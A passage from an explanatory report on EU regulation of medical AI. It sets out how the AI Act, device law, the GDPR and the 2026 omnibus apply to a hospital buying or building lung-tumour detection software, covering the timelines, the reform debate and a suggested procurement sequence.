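Most of the duplication falls on the maker. Both device law and the AI Act require risk management, a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The maker can combine these, and the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment.

The main official advice on the overlap is AIB's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, a set of questions and answers from June 2025 by two groups that represent national authorities, one for medical devices and one for AI. It states that its answers are not legally binding and are primarily for manufacturers, and it predates the omnibus. A hospital can use it to learn which documents a manufacturer should have, but it was not written as a hospital procedure.

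The hospital encounters the same facts in several documents. Security measures for the lung software, for example, could appear in the technical documentation, the instructions, the data contract and the privacy assessment. Each document has a different purpose, but the hospital can keep one description of the system and refer to it in the other documents.

The AI Act also requires public bodies and providers of public services to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain listed uses of AI, including emergency patient triage. Ordinary diagnostic software does not need one, because it is high-risk under device law and not as a listed use. The assessment looks like a duplicate of the privacy assessment, and the omnibus lets a hospital that has to write both reuse the relevant parts.

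Ethics review is part of this sequence only when someone carries out a study. Device law requires an ethics committee to review any clinical investigation, meaning a systematic study of a device's safety or performance in people. If the study uses a certified product as intended, EU law adds formal steps mainly when patients undergo extra invasive or burdensome procedures. Otherwise, whether a committee has to be involved depends largely on national law.

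Running the lung software silently on current patients would involve no extra procedures. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a research ethics committee to examine a hospital's use of a tool. The hospital in Brussels that added a language model to its records asked its committee to classify the project, but another hospital could start a similar project without asking.

The omnibus also lets makers of medical devices use the AI Act's scheme for testing unfinished AI in real conditions. They need a testing plan and, in general, the participants' informed consent. The scheme leaves any ethics review to other EU or national laws.

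### Software that a hospital makes for itself

If the hospital's own engineers built the lung software, Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation could exempt it from most of the rules for makers. The software would need no notified body and no CE mark, but it would still have to meet the regulation's general requirements on safety and performance. The hospital must also:

- keep the software within its own legal entity
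- build and use it under a suitable quality management system
- justify in writing why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs well enough
- document the design, purpose and performance
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and states that it meets the general requirements
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems
- give the authorities information about it on request

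The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale, and member states may add restrictions.

The written justification is the hardest condition to meet for a common task such as finding lung tumours, because companies already sell software for it. A hospital might argue that existing products perform badly on its scanners or patients, but it would need test results to support this. Saving money would not by itself show that patients' needs are unmet.

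The ban on transfers creates a problem for small hospitals. A hospital with engineers cannot share an exempt tool with a neighbouring hospital that has the patients if the two belong to separate legal entities.

Most of the AI Act may also not apply to an in-house tool. Medical AI is usually high-risk because it needs an outside assessment, which exempt software does not. On a plain reading, the high-risk duties would not apply to hospital-built software unless it had one of the Act's listed uses, such as emergency triage. The hospital, like the Mayo Clinic's review board, would mostly be checking its own work, although the GDPR would still apply in full.

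### The timetable and the two reforms

The omnibus is adopted law and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The revision of device law is still a proposal.

| Date | What happens | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 August 2027 | Deadlines for the Commission to publish guidelines on overlaps and to specify which AI Act duties makers may skip because device law gives equal protection | Adopted |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for separate designation under the AI Act | Adopted |
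| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices | Adopted |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Adopted |
| Not fixed | Medical devices leave most of the AI Act | Proposed |

Software already on the market before August 2028 will not have to meet the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the maker sold the first unit of that model. If the maker first sold the lung software in 2027, a private hospital could buy it in 2029 with no AI Act evidence, and the hospital would not have the Act's oversight duties for it either. This spares makers from repeating work on existing products, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

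The omnibus lets existing notified bodies assess AI requirements for 18 months under certain conditions, but this period ends about six months before the duties begin. If designation under the AI Act is slow, manufacturers could have too few qualified assessors when they need them.

The European Commission (2025) proposed revising device law on 16 December 2025. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU instead writes AI requirements into the law for each type of product.

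By June 2026, national governments had read almost all of the proposal. The Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several governments supported a single set of rules for AI devices, and that some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for these devices. Health ministers agreed on a common position on 8 December, according to *MDR-Reform*, a statement from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland.

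The European Parliament's health committee has also adopted a position, which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, the Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027. It must then agree on a final text with national governments, so a hospital should plan for the dates already adopted.

### The dispute over simplification

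Device makers say the current system is unpredictable and makes them do the same administrative work twice. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) supports certificates without an expiry date and simpler approval of changes, and had also wanted separate AI rules for its sector. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) reports that the omnibus deal kept devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The association promises to keep pressing its case in the revision of device law.

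The Commission estimates that its revision would save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs (EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025)). Hospitals also have an interest in the revision, because a rule that drives a useful scanner or program off the market can harm patients. The Council of the European Union's report describes shortages and the withdrawal of critical devices after the present rules took effect, and the EU has had to extend the transition periods several times.

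Some critics think the omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has delayed the burden but has not reduced it much.

Digital-rights groups, including the European network EDRi, have opposed the EU's digital omnibus plans as a rollback of existing protections. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that for medical devices, exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but some governments without that interest also worry about the combined effect of the proposed simplifications.

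The Commission published an estimate of savings but decided that a full impact assessment was unnecessary because the main features of device law would stay the same. That reasoning is weak for AI, since moving devices out of most of the AI Act would be a substantial change. The Commission has not estimated what patients might lose.

Much of the dispute concerns makers' paperwork, on which the two sides disagree less than they appear to. If one file proves that the lung software's training data were representative, a second file adds nothing for patients. The omnibus already addresses this duplication by letting the Commission lift makers' AI Act duties where device law protects people equally well.

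The omnibus does not let the Commission set aside hospitals' duties under the AI Act, but a move to Section B would stop those duties from applying directly, and device law has few duties for hospitals that could replace them. When the EU made this move for machinery, it told the Commission to carry over the requirements for products and their makers, but not the duties of the organisations that use them. If medical devices follow the same pattern, hospitals would no longer have explicit duties to assign trained overseers and to suspend use of a dangerous tool. The EU could avoid this by keeping hospitals' duties in force while it merges makers' duties into device law.

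### A sequence for a hospital buying now

The three laws do not add up to one procedure, but a hospital buying the lung software in early 2027 could build one from them:

| Step | Does EU law require the hospital to do it? |
| --- | --- |
| Check that the certificate covers the planned use | Not as a separate step |
| Compare the maker's security requirements with the hospital's network, then test the connection | It must keep patient data secure, but the GDPR does not prescribe this test |
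| Complete the privacy assessment before signing the contract | Yes, before the data use starts, though not necessarily before signing |
| Ask an ethics committee in writing whether any pilot is research | Not for ordinary use |
| Test the software on local scans | No specific duty |
| Name a person who can switch it off, and the results that would justify doing so | The AI Act will require trained overseers from August 2028, but no named thresholds |
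| Repeat the relevant steps after an update | Yes for the privacy assessment, if the risk changes |

The hospital should also ask for the AI Act evidence in the contract, since the law may never require the maker of an older product to produce it.

This is a better starting point than most US hospitals have, because the privacy assessment is compulsory and an outside body has examined the software. But the hospital still has to choose the accuracy threshold, the number of test scans and the people responsible. Nobody can yet study how well hospitals comply with the high-risk duties, because they have not begun. The omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on the duties of organisations that use AI, but sets no deadline. Those guidelines could supply some of the missing detail for hospitals.
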